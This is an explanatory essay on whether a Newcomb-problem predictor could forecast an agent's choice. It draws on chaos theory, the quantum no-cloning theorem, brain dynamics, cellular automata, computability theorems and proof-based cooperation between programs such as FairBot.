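In chaotic systems, small errors about the starting state grow exponentially, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If δ₀ is the predictor's error in measuring the starting state, then the error after time t is roughly:

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which the error grows. If λ is negative, the error shrinks. If it is positive, the error doubles in a time T = 0.693/λ, and the formula can also take this form:

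δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/T)

The formula applies only while the error is small. Once the error is as large as the whole range of possible states, the measurement is useless.

Suppose errors double every tenth of a second and the agent deliberates for ten minutes. The initial error doubles 6,000 times, growing by a factor of 2^6000, so the predictor has to know the starting state to 6,000 more binary digits than it needs at the end. Each extra digit halves the initial error and extends the forecast by a tenth of a second. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend it by only one second.

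No measurement could provide so many digits. Improving precision from one metre to the width of an atom takes about 33 binary digits, enough to forecast 3.3 seconds. Reaching the Planck length, where physicists suspect that ordinary ideas of distance stop applying, takes about 116 digits, enough for 11.6 seconds. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the digits have to come from measurement. But if errors doubled only once a minute, ten digits would be enough for the whole deliberation.

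Nobody knows how fast errors double in a human brain, or whether a single rate could describe it. In *Is cortical criticality unique?*, a 2016 study of model brain networks, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 18 per second. At that rate errors double every 39 milliseconds, and a ten-minute forecast would use up about 15,600 binary digits of precision.

Other models give a different answer. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses its charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) describes earlier results in which networks made only of such neurons recover from small disturbances. Networks can become chaotic if each neuron's voltage rises faster as it approaches firing, as in real neurons. According to *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024),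 whether a network is stable or chaotic also depends on how abruptly its neurons begin to fire. The figure of 18 per second is therefore only an example from one model.

### States that cannot be copied

In classical physics, sensitive dependence is only a practical problem. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) points out that no known classical principle stops a predictor from measuring the starting state to any precision without disturbing it. Quantum mechanics has such a principle, the no-cloning theorem. Under this theorem, no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

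The proof is short. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that determine the probabilities of measurement results. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a combination separately. The machine must therefore turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into this:

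α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two real copies of the combination would instead be in this state:

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The two expressions agree only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails for every true combination.

Measuring the original qubit does not get around this. One measurement gives a single result, 0 or 1, and generally destroys the rest of the information about α and β. A predictor with many copies could measure them all and work out both numbers, but the theorem rules out making the copies. (If the predictor knows how someone prepared the state, it can prepare another one in the same way. Nobody has such a recipe for an agent's brain.)

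The limit would remain even if the world were deterministic. Bohmian mechanics, for example, is deterministic but makes the same experimental predictions as standard quantum mechanics. Aaronson notes that it moves all the randomness back to the beginning of time, and that its determinism makes no difference to actual prediction. The complete initial state fixes the choice, but no predictor inside the world can learn that state.

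Aaronson thinks the serious obstacle to predicting people is gathering the information, rather than computing with it. To predict Bob, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than he has. (A predictor with much less time or power than the agent faces a separate problem.) Bob could defy a forecast he knew about, but Alice can seal hers in an envelope until he has chosen. It may still be physically impossible for her to learn enough about Bob without destroying him. Neal's conditions for a valid Newcomb problem include a similar restriction.

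One critic objected that debates about free will don't need the no-cloning theorem, because brains are already hard to predict for many ordinary reasons. Aaronson replies that future technology, such as swarms of tiny robots that scan the brain from inside, might overcome any practical obstacle, so only a law of nature would stop every possible predictor. That is a good reply if the question is what any predictor could ever do, but anyone trying to build one today would run into the ordinary obstacles long before the quantum one.

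The no-cloning theorem also matters only if microscopic quantum states can affect the choice. In a possible chain of events that Aaronson describes, an electron in the brain absorbs a single photon, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a channel in a neuron's wall. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn. He considers it an open question whether such chains occur and whether they take seconds, hours or days. If they take days, a predictor who fills the boxes an hour before the choice can ignore them.

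He also explores a more speculative idea, though he says he is skeptical of it. Some quantum states that affect decisions might have remained undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, and perhaps nobody could assign them even a probability. A predictor then could not calculate how likely an agent was to one-box, though it could still record how often its forecasts came true.

### Near the border and far from it

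These limits don't prevent a predictor from learning a lot about an agent, and it may need little information to tell the one-box set from the two-box set.

The possible initial states are like places on a map 1,000 km wide. States that lead the agent to one-box fill the western half, states that lead it to two-box fill the eastern half, and a straight border separates them. The predictor can locate the agent's state to within 10 km. If the state is 300 km west of the border, the predictor can be certain that the agent will one-box. If it is 4 km west, the measurement is compatible with either choice. Only states within 10 km of the border can cause a mistake, and they cover 2% of the map. If states are spread evenly, the predictor is right at least 98% of the time without ever knowing a state's exact location.

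The border may be much more complicated than this. For example, an agent's state could be a number between 0 and 1. Every tenth of a second, the agent doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Any error in the predictor's knowledge of the number doubles at every step, as in the illustration above. After ten minutes, the agent one-boxes if the number is below 0.5.

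This choice depends only on the 6,001st binary digit of the starting number. Starting numbers that lead to one-boxing alternate with those that lead to two-boxing, in stripes too narrow for any instrument to distinguish. A predictor who knows only the first 6,000 digits can do no better than chance.

A second agent could go through the same process but one-box if the average of all the numbers over the ten minutes is above a threshold, which is a stable feature of the agent. That average is very close to the share of ones among the first 6,000 binary digits of the starting number. For nearly all starting numbers, this share is close to half, like the share of heads in 6,000 coin tosses. More than 99% of starting numbers give an average between 0.48 and 0.52, so a predictor can do very well by learning the threshold, even if it knows nothing about the starting number.

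| Agent's threshold | Starting numbers that lead to one-boxing | Best forecast | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Nearly 100% | One-boxing | Nearly 100% |
| 0.49 | 94% | One-boxing | 94% |
| 0.50 | 50% | Either | 50% |
| 0.51 | 6% | Two-boxing | 94% |
| 0.60 | Nearly 0% | Two-boxing | Nearly 100% |

Errors grow equally fast in both agents, but only the second is predictable from coarse data. So a short error-doubling time doesn't show that a choice is unpredictable. It also matters whether the choice depends on fine details or on something that stays much the same when those details change. Even the second agent is unpredictable when the threshold is very close to 0.5.

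The same reasoning applies to the objects and signals in Ismael's arguments. An unexpected flash of light changes the agent's state, but it changes the choice only if it moves the state across the border.

How many agents can be near the border depends on the accuracy the predictor wants. Suppose coarse data reveal the choices of a share s of agents, and the predictor tosses a coin for the rest. If s is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, the accuracy is:

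R = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

An R of 0.9 requires coarse data to be enough to predict the choices of 80% of agents, and an R of 0.999 requires 99.8%. EDT and CDT begin to conflict once R exceeds 0.5005, which requires the predictor to be sure about only slightly more than one agent in 1,000.

### What would have to be true of brains

Coarse data would be enough only if people's choices depended mainly on features of the brain that survive small disturbances and are large enough to measure without changing how the person thinks. A preference that depends on the combined activity of a million neurons might meet both conditions, but one that depends on exactly when a single neuron fires probably would not.

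Both kinds of behaviour can occur together in model networks. In *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), simulated networks recovered from extremely small disturbances, but removing a single spike (one firing of one neuron) made the later spikes diverge exponentially fast from their original pattern. The average firing rate hardly changed, because one extra spike elsewhere immediately made up for the missing one. A predictor could forecast a choice that depended on the average rate without tracking individual spikes, but one missing spike could change a choice that depended on the exact pattern.

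*Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model that represents a few quantities using many more neurons than it needs. The timing of individual spikes varied widely, but the network's representation remained stable. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports that even in strongly chaotic networks, single neurons can at times respond to an input at precise, repeatable moments. These models show that a brain could work in a way that makes coarse data enough for a predictor, but not that human brains do.

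Experiments on animals show that small disturbances can spread a long way. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons had become more active and fewer than 1% less active. From these neurons' activity, a computer program could identify which of up to ten neurons had been stimulated, with about 60% accuracy. Soon after the stimulation ended, it could no longer do so.

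The result does not give a doubling time for errors, because measuring error growth would require comparing two brains that start in almost the same state, and the researchers averaged over many trials. The signal may have disappeared because the disturbance died out, or because it continued in a form that the program could not recognise. In their commentary on the experiment, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) treat it as an open question which features of network activity matter for behaviour.

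A single neuron can sometimes affect what an animal does. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex could make a whisker move. Stimulating one neuron in an area that processes touch had a weak but detectable effect on behaviour. An animal about to move or stay still may be very close to the border between the two, so these results do not show that one neuron could change a decision the animal had strong reasons to make.

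Other evidence suggests that brains are less noisy than they look. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) report that when mice touched objects with their whiskers, the responses of the recorded neurons often varied as little as theory allows. Some apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from movements and sensations that the researchers did not track but that a predictor could in principle measure.

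Nobody can make a person deliberate twice from almost exactly the same state, but asking the same question on two occasions gives some indirect evidence about whether microscopic details decide the answer. Participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated their survey answers about 80% of the time after two weeks. The microscopic details of their brains must have changed enormously in the meantime, so those details probably did not decide most of the answers. Survey answers may be a poor guide to difficult decisions, though. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly forecasts which dinners, films and socks people will choose but is regularly wrong about their life-changing decisions.

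Aaronson also explains that a full scan of a person would be possible only if the smallest details that matter for thought were far larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem becomes important. Robots could then record everything relevant without disturbing it. But neurons fire only when their input passes a threshold, so a few molecules could sometimes determine whether a neuron fires, and the effect could spread. He contrasts this with the weather, where adding one butterfly would probably leave the chance of a storm in Shanghai next year almost unchanged. In his view, whether the gap in scale exists is an empirical question for neuroscience.

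## Whether a deterministic process can be forecast faster than it runs

Even a predictor that knew the agent's complete initial state would still have to work out which choice that state leads to. It could run the laws forward one step at a time, but that is simulation, and on a machine only as fast as the agent it would take about as long as the agent's own deliberation. To finish sooner on such a machine, the predictor would need a way to reach the answer without computing every step.

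Cellular automata are among the simplest systems in which to look for a way to forecast a process faster than it runs. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each live or dead, that all change together in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

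### A shortcut for Rule 90

In Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is live now. If the row starts with a single live cell at position 0, the live cells in the pattern match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

| Step | Row of Pascal's triangle | Positions of live cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
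| 4 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | −4, 4 |

Each number in the triangle is a binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things from t. After t steps, the cell at position x is live if C(t, k) is odd, where k = (t + x)/2. If t + x is odd, the cell is dead.

A theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes it unnecessary to calculate the coefficient. It implies that C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. Here are two cells after 1,000 steps:

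| Number | In binary |
|---|---|
| t = 1,000 | 1111101000 |
| k = 40, for the cell 920 places to the left | 0000101000 |
| k = 508, for the cell 16 places to the right | 0111111100 |

In binary, 1,000 has a 1 everywhere 40 does, so the cell 920 places to the left is live. The number 508 has a 1 in the sixteens place, where 1,000 has a 0, so the cell 16 places to the right is dead. Each answer requires comparing ten binary digits, while running the automaton for 1,000 steps takes about a million cell updates.

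A similar shortcut works from any starting row. Whether a given cell is live after 1,000 steps depends on just 64 of the starting cells, which can be identified using Lucas's theorem. The cell will be live if an odd number of those 64 are live at the start. If an agent's choice depended on that cell, a predictor could therefore forecast the choice by checking the 64 starting cells, without computing the steps in between.

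The predictor would have to get all 64 cells right, though, because changing any one of them reverses the outcome. Similarly, anyone who knew the 6,001st binary digit of the starting number could immediately forecast the choice of the agent described earlier who repeatedly doubles a number. A process can therefore be very sensitive to its starting state and still be easy to compute.

### What is known about Rule 110

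In Rule 110, a dead cell becomes live if its right-hand neighbour is live, and a live cell dies only if both its neighbours are live. Nobody has found a shortcut for it like the one for Rule 90. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can run any computer program if the starting row encodes that program. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore work for every program.

In 2006 the computer scientists Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The prediction problem is to determine, for a given starting row, whether a certain cell will be live after t steps, where t is not much larger than the length of the row. It is in P because running the automaton takes about t² updates. It is P-complete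 because every other problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110 with little computation.

The result mainly concerns how much time many processors could save by sharing the work. For Rule 90, 64 processors could each look up one starting cell and then combine their results in pairs, which would take only six more rounds. If someone found a method for Rule 110 that cut the number of rounds as drastically, every problem in P would have such a method. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

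P-completeness does not imply that a single processor needs all t² updates. For example, a table could list every pattern of 20 cells along with the state of the middle ten cells five steps later. One look-up would then replace 70 updates. Making the table would take about 73 million updates, so it would be worthwhile only for a very long run or many runs. P-completeness also does not imply that every starting row is hard to predict, since a row of dead cells in Rule 110 stays dead.

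The table is an example of a general trick. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites a theorem about programs that take f(n) steps on an input of length n. For any positive ε, however small, a machine that does more in each step can get the same result in εf(n) + n steps. Since a constant-factor saving like this is nearly always available, the interesting question is whether a larger saving is possible.

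### Methods that must work for every agent

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that no program can forecast every agent's decisions. He models agents as "deciders", programs that receive a description of a problem and answer yes, answer no, or run forever. He adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

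Suppose there were a program, Forecast, that took any decider's code and any problem and always correctly returned "yes", "no" or "never". Someone could then write a decider called Contrary, which works like this:

1. It receives the code of some decider.
2. It uses Forecast to find out what that decider would answer if given its own code as the problem.
3. It answers no if Forecast returns "yes", and yes if Forecast returns "no" or "never".

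When Contrary receives its own code as input, it outputs "no" if Forecast returns "yes", and "yes" if Forecast returns "no" or "never". Forecast is wrong in every case, so it cannot exist.

*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives nearly the same construction but concludes that the part of the mind responsible for free choice must be outside physics. The construction doesn't support this conclusion, because the agent that defies its forecast is an ordinary program that any physical computer could run if the forecasting program existed.

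The argument also gives both programs unlimited time, but an agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose eventually. Lloyd accepts that a deadline changes the result. If a decider that has not answered after T steps counts as having answered no, the predictor can always compute its decision by running it for T steps. Lloyd therefore uses a technique Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to ask how long a general forecasting method must take.

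Suppose we make a table with a row for every decider that meets the deadline. The columns are problems, and since a decider's code can serve as a problem, each decider has a column too. The corner of the table might look like this:

| | Code of decider 1 | Code of decider 2 | Code of decider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
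| Contrary | no | yes | no |

Contrary reverses the answers on the diagonal, so it differs from every decider in at least one column and cannot be any of them. If a predictor could find every entry in the table within the deadline, Contrary could use the same method, reverse the answer and still meet the deadline. Contrary would then be one of the deciders, which is impossible. A method that can forecast every decider must therefore sometimes take longer than the deadline.

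This sketch ignores the few extra steps that Contrary needs to copy its input and reverse the answer, but the time hierarchy theorem allows for them. According to Zwirn and Delahaye's version, computers can solve more problems with slightly more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps, whatever constant factor one allows. So no method can speed up a universal machine, one that can run every program, by more than a factor of about log² n.

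The time hierarchy theorem also implies, without any unproved assumption, that no method can jump ahead in Rule 110 from every starting row as quickly as we can in Rule 90. Lucas's theorem lets us jump to step t of Rule 90 with an amount of work that depends on the number of digits in t. Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can run other programs without slowing them down too much. An equally quick method for every starting row of Rule 110 would therefore let us jump to the end of exponentially long computations, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

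### How far the theorems apply to people

Lloyd sometimes states his result more strongly than his proof allows. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof shows only that a method for forecasting every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider. It permits a method that is much quicker than nearly all of them.

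Lloyd also gives an example of such a method. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew what he would order because she had seen him order it many times, so she had no need to reproduce his deliberation.

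For a Newcomb predictor, the most important question is how often a quick method fails. According to research Lloyd mentions on approximate versions of the halting problem, any forecasting program must fail in some share of cases, but better programs can fail less often. A predictor with an R of 0.9 can be wrong about one agent in ten. The theorems do not show that agents like Contrary are nearly that common, and Contrary can defy its forecast only by running the predictor's own method.

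*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) gives another argument against a universal predictor. Suppose a predictor running on a universal computer could reproduce every program's output in less time than the program takes. For any output, some program on that computer produces it fastest. The predictor would have to produce the same output on the same computer even faster, which is a contradiction.

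The argument is valid but shows very little about deliberation. The fastest program that outputs "one-boxing" presumably just prints it. The contradiction arises because nobody can speed up that program, so the argument doesn't rule out a predictor that can speed up only programs that deliberate for an hour before printing the answer.

### Defining computational irreducibility

Wolfram makes a broader claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. He thinks many processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find their state after n steps is to go through all n steps. He also suspects that the human brain is such a process, and that this is why our will appears to be free. Computational irreducibility is a conjecture supported by examples, mostly cellular automata whose patterns look too complicated for any formula.

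Zwirn and Delahaye explain why it is hard to define this idea exactly. Taken literally, it requires that every method go through exactly the same states as the process. But a program could run a cellular automaton with live and dead cells exchanged, then swap them back at the end. That program would never pass through the original states, but it would save no work. The definition therefore has to allow for states that are different but closely related, and it is unclear how different they can be.

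It is also unclear whether the definition should be about a method's steps or the time it takes. A process might be impossible to forecast faster than it runs but still allow a method with completely different steps. The steps matter more for deciding whether prediction requires simulation, while the time matters more for a predictor with a deadline.

The number of steps a process takes depends partly on the machine that runs it. Checking whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards takes about n² steps on an idealised computer with one memory tape, and about n steps on one with two. A one-tape machine can always do the work of a machine with more tapes in about the square of the time. A definition that depended on such differences would partly describe the machine and not only the process.

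Zwirn and Delahaye propose their own definition of irreducibility for functions f(n), such as the state of an automaton after n steps. As Krumm and Müller (2023) summarize it in *Free Agency and Determinism*, f is irreducible if every efficient program that computes f(n) must essentially also compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if f is irreducible, no method can find the nth state faster than simulation does. Rule 90 with one live cell is not irreducible, because Lucas's theorem gives the state of any cell at step 1,000 without computing the first 999 rows. Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions meet the definition.

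### Must the predictor contain the agent?

Krumm and Müller are less interested in speed than in whether every successful prediction of an agent must include something like a copy of the agent's thinking, even if the prediction takes far longer than the thinking did.

In one thought experiment, a cook called John can make thousands of different breakfasts and chooses according to his mood. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned him and his apartment in perfect detail and locked the data in a safe with a powerful computer. The computer predicts the omelette, though it may not finish until after breakfast. The question is whether anything in the safe corresponded to John's memory of his wife.

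Krumm and Müller think that if the computer could correctly predict John's choice by means completely unrelated to his thoughts, John would have reason to worry that those thoughts were not really the source of his choice. But if every successful prediction has to represent those thoughts, then John, understood as the pattern of thoughts and emotions in his brain, is the source of his choice wherever the pattern occurs. They call this property computational sourcehood.

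Their conjecture is that there is a large class of programs that every universal machine must run in essentially the same way. If it is true, then for most inputs the machine can produce such a program's output only by passing through copies of the program's successive states.

The universal machines in textbooks reproduce each state of the program they simulate. Krumm and Müller describe one by the computer scientist Fred Hennie. It stores the simulated program's instructions, memory and current position. In each cycle, it looks up the instruction that applies, changes the stored memory accordingly and moves the position marker. After each cycle, anyone who knows the encoding can read off the simulated program's exact state.

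The conjecture cannot be true of every program. Krumm and Müller imagine a program that computes an enormous prime number, ignores it and outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop immediately. They therefore restrict the conjecture to programs that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, but they don't define this class.

They also need to define what it means for one machine to contain copies of another's states. Their first idea is that a simple function should be enough to read the program's state from the universal machine's state. Two examples show what is wrong with it:

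- **A clock.** A machine that does nothing but count steps can seem to simulate every program. The function that reads it can take the number on the clock, run the program for that many steps itself and report the result. Even a function that runs in an amount of time proportional to the size of what it reads can do this.
- **Encryption.** A universal machine could run a program step by step while keeping all but one or two cells of the program's working memory encrypted, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. It would contain all the program's states, but no simple function could read them.

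The encryption example relies on three assumptions that Krumm and Müller state only informally, but they still conclude from it that simplicity is the wrong requirement. They suggest requiring instead that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine, which seems to exclude the clock. They do not yet have a satisfactory definition of similarity, so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove.

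A proof that some deterministic processes cannot be forecast faster than they run would matter a great deal for a predictor that had to reproduce the complete behaviour of every possible agent. It would not by itself settle whether an ordinary Newcomb predictor must simulate the agent, because that predictor has an easier task. It forecasts one choice between two options, it can specialise in human beings or in one particular program, and it can sometimes be wrong. Similarly, forecasting whether John's breakfast will contain maple syrup is much easier than forecasting which of thousands of breakfasts he will cook.

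A special-purpose predictor can forecast a choice without reproducing the agent's calculation. Suppose an agent one-boxes if a certain number is prime, and checks this by dividing the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on. A predictor could instead use Wilson's theorem, which states that a whole number p greater than 1 is prime exactly when the product of all the smaller positive whole numbers is one less than a multiple of p. For 7, the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 is 720, which is one less than 7 × 103. The predictor repeats none of the agent's divisions, but for large numbers its method takes longer than the agent's.

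Rule 90 also shows how hard it is to tell which programs the conjecture should cover. A program that runs Rule 90 step by step doesn't look trivial or wasteful to someone who has never heard of Lucas's theorem, but a universal machine could detect such a program and use the theorem. If there is a similar theorem about some part of human deliberation, we may not know it yet.

### The cost of finding a shortcut

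The theorems about speed apply to general methods, which have to handle a whole family of agents, and set no limit on how fast a single choice by a single agent can be predicted. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest way to compute one particular result is always a program that just prints it. If an agent's choice is determined, either a program that prints "one-boxing" or one that prints "two-boxing" predicts it correctly, and both run almost instantly.

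The predictor doesn't know which of the two programs to use. If it has to simulate the agent to find out, the one-line program saves no work. A fair comparison must therefore include the work of finding the program as well as running it.

The complexity of an answer doesn't indicate how much computation a forecast needs. Zwirn and Delahaye discuss the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to produce a result from its shortest description. Every yes-or-no answer has hardly any logical depth, even if the agent needed a year to reach it. All the difficulty is in working out which answer follows from which initial state.

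A predictor can use the same shortcut on many agents, which spreads the time spent finding it across all of them. Suppose simulating one agent takes an hour, but the predictor could spend 1,000 hours finding a shortcut that lets it forecast each agent's choice in a minute.

| Number of agents | Simulating each one | Finding and using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,017 hours |
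| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 1,167 hours |

The predictor can also do the 1,000 hours of work before it meets any of the agents. If it has only a minute to fill the boxes after meeting one, the shortcut may be worthwhile even for a single agent. In Neal's scheme for sorting people into groups, the predictor likewise does the sampling before it meets the agent.

### Faster machines

The theorems are about the number of computational steps, not the time in seconds. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a modern computer finishes the same program sooner than an old computer does. If an agent deliberates for an hour, a predictor whose machine is 60 times as fast can simulate the deliberation in a minute, even if the process is computationally irreducible. As Aaronson observed of Alice and Bob, the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent.

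Lloyd himself imagines scientists simulating a person's brain so quickly that the computer reaches the decision first. He also points out that simulating the process of deciding usually takes less work than simulating the whole person. There must be some limit to how far faster hardware can help. Calude and colleagues cite a result that the time t and energy E needed for a computation of n steps must satisfy this inequality, in which h is Planck's constant:

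t ≥ n² × h/(2πE)

They conclude that computations of more than 10³⁰ steps are not feasible. That limit could rule out simulating every particle in a person's body for an hour, but a simulation of only what matters to the choice might need far fewer steps.

If the agent's deliberation has no shortcut, a predictor with a fast enough computer can still fill the boxes in time, but only by simulating that deliberation.

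### Predicting coarse features

A predictor may be able to avoid most of the work if it doesn't need the details. Krumm and Müller give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate from Kepler's laws without considering the planet's molecules.

Something similar can happen in cellular automata. In Rule 146, a dead cell becomes live if exactly one of its neighbours is live, and a live cell survives only if both its neighbours are live. Random starting rows produce irregular patterns. But if we divide the row into blocks of three and track only whether all three cells in each block are live, the behaviour becomes very simple.

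Three live cells in a row can come only from five live cells in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. A block is therefore fully live after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were fully live at the start. Similarly, a block will be fully live after 3,000 steps only if every cell within 3,000 places of it was live at the start. A predictor who finds one dead cell in that range can ignore the other cells and conclude that the block won't be fully live, but still won't know which of the block's cells will be live.

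Coarse-graining replaces a system's details with a simpler description that has its own rule. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported finding coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including Rule 110, which can run any computer program. A process may therefore have no general shortcut for predicting its details but still have one for predicting some of its large-scale features.

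Coarse-graining helps only if the simpler description preserves what the predictor is trying to forecast. Since Rule 110 can run any program, a starting row could encode an agent that deliberates for a long time and then records its choice in one cell. A description that merges this cell with its neighbours might lose the choice.

A coarse outcome does not guarantee a faster forecast either. Taking one box is a coarse outcome, because many arrangements of the atoms in the agent's hand and brain amount to the same choice. Rule 146 was easy to predict because whether a block is full depends only on which blocks were full earlier. The agent who keeps doubling a number makes an equally coarse choice, but that choice depends on one minute detail of the starting number.

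## Predicting a program by reasoning about its code

If the agent is a program and the predictor can read its text, the predictor can sometimes see which parts of a long calculation matter to the choice. Here is an agent that follows three instructions:

1. If the transparent box holds less than $5,000, set CHOICE to one-boxing. Otherwise set CHOICE to two-boxing.
2. Calculate the first trillion digits of π and save them in a file.
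3. Output CHOICE.

The transparent box holds $1,000, so instruction 1 selects one-boxing. Instruction 2 doesn't change CHOICE, and its calculation stops after a fixed number of digits, so the program will reach instruction 3. A predictor who notices this can forecast one-boxing within seconds by reproducing only the test in instruction 1, while a simulation would have to calculate all the digits. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, make similar inferences when they delete calculations whose results the program never uses.

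This method fails if instruction 3 is changed slightly, so that the program one-boxes when the last digit in the file is even and two-boxes when it is odd. The predictor can still see what the choice depends on, but now it also needs to know the digit.

### Rice's theorem

No method of reading code can determine what every program will choose. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as outputting "one-boxing", and others lack it, no method can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if".

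No general method can determine from an agent's code whether it will one-box. To prove this, take any program Q and write an agent that first runs Q and then one-boxes. This agent one-boxes exactly when Q eventually stops. A method that could determine whether any given agent one-boxes could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

As with Lloyd's argument, if the agents must choose by a deadline, the obstacle becomes the time needed to predict them. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a method that sometimes gives no answer. Tools that check software for errors are possible despite the theorem because they raise some false alarms or miss some errors. A predictor could similarly base its forecast on the code when its analysis gives an answer, and toss a coin when it doesn't.

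How often a predictor can work out an agent's choice from its code depends on who writes the agents. Programmers can make the choice easy or hard to work out, and in some games they benefit from making it easy.

### Programs that compare their texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Both programs are then predictor and agent at once. Suppose a program earns these points:

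| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| It defects | 3 | 1 |

Without access to each other's text, each program does better by defecting. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

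Comparing the texts works as a forecast because an identical program will make the same comparison and get the same result. Neither program has to run the other. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the test, since the test checks a program's text rather than its behavior. But this also makes the test fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two copies will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

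### Cooperation through proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers.

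FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, all predicted the outcome wrongly at first.

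In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), then it also proves P. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second one does. The argument then goes like this:

1. Each program's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A.
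2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it searches for and cooperates. Only step 1 is about the programs, and it uses one rule from each. The programs can otherwise differ, even in programming language.

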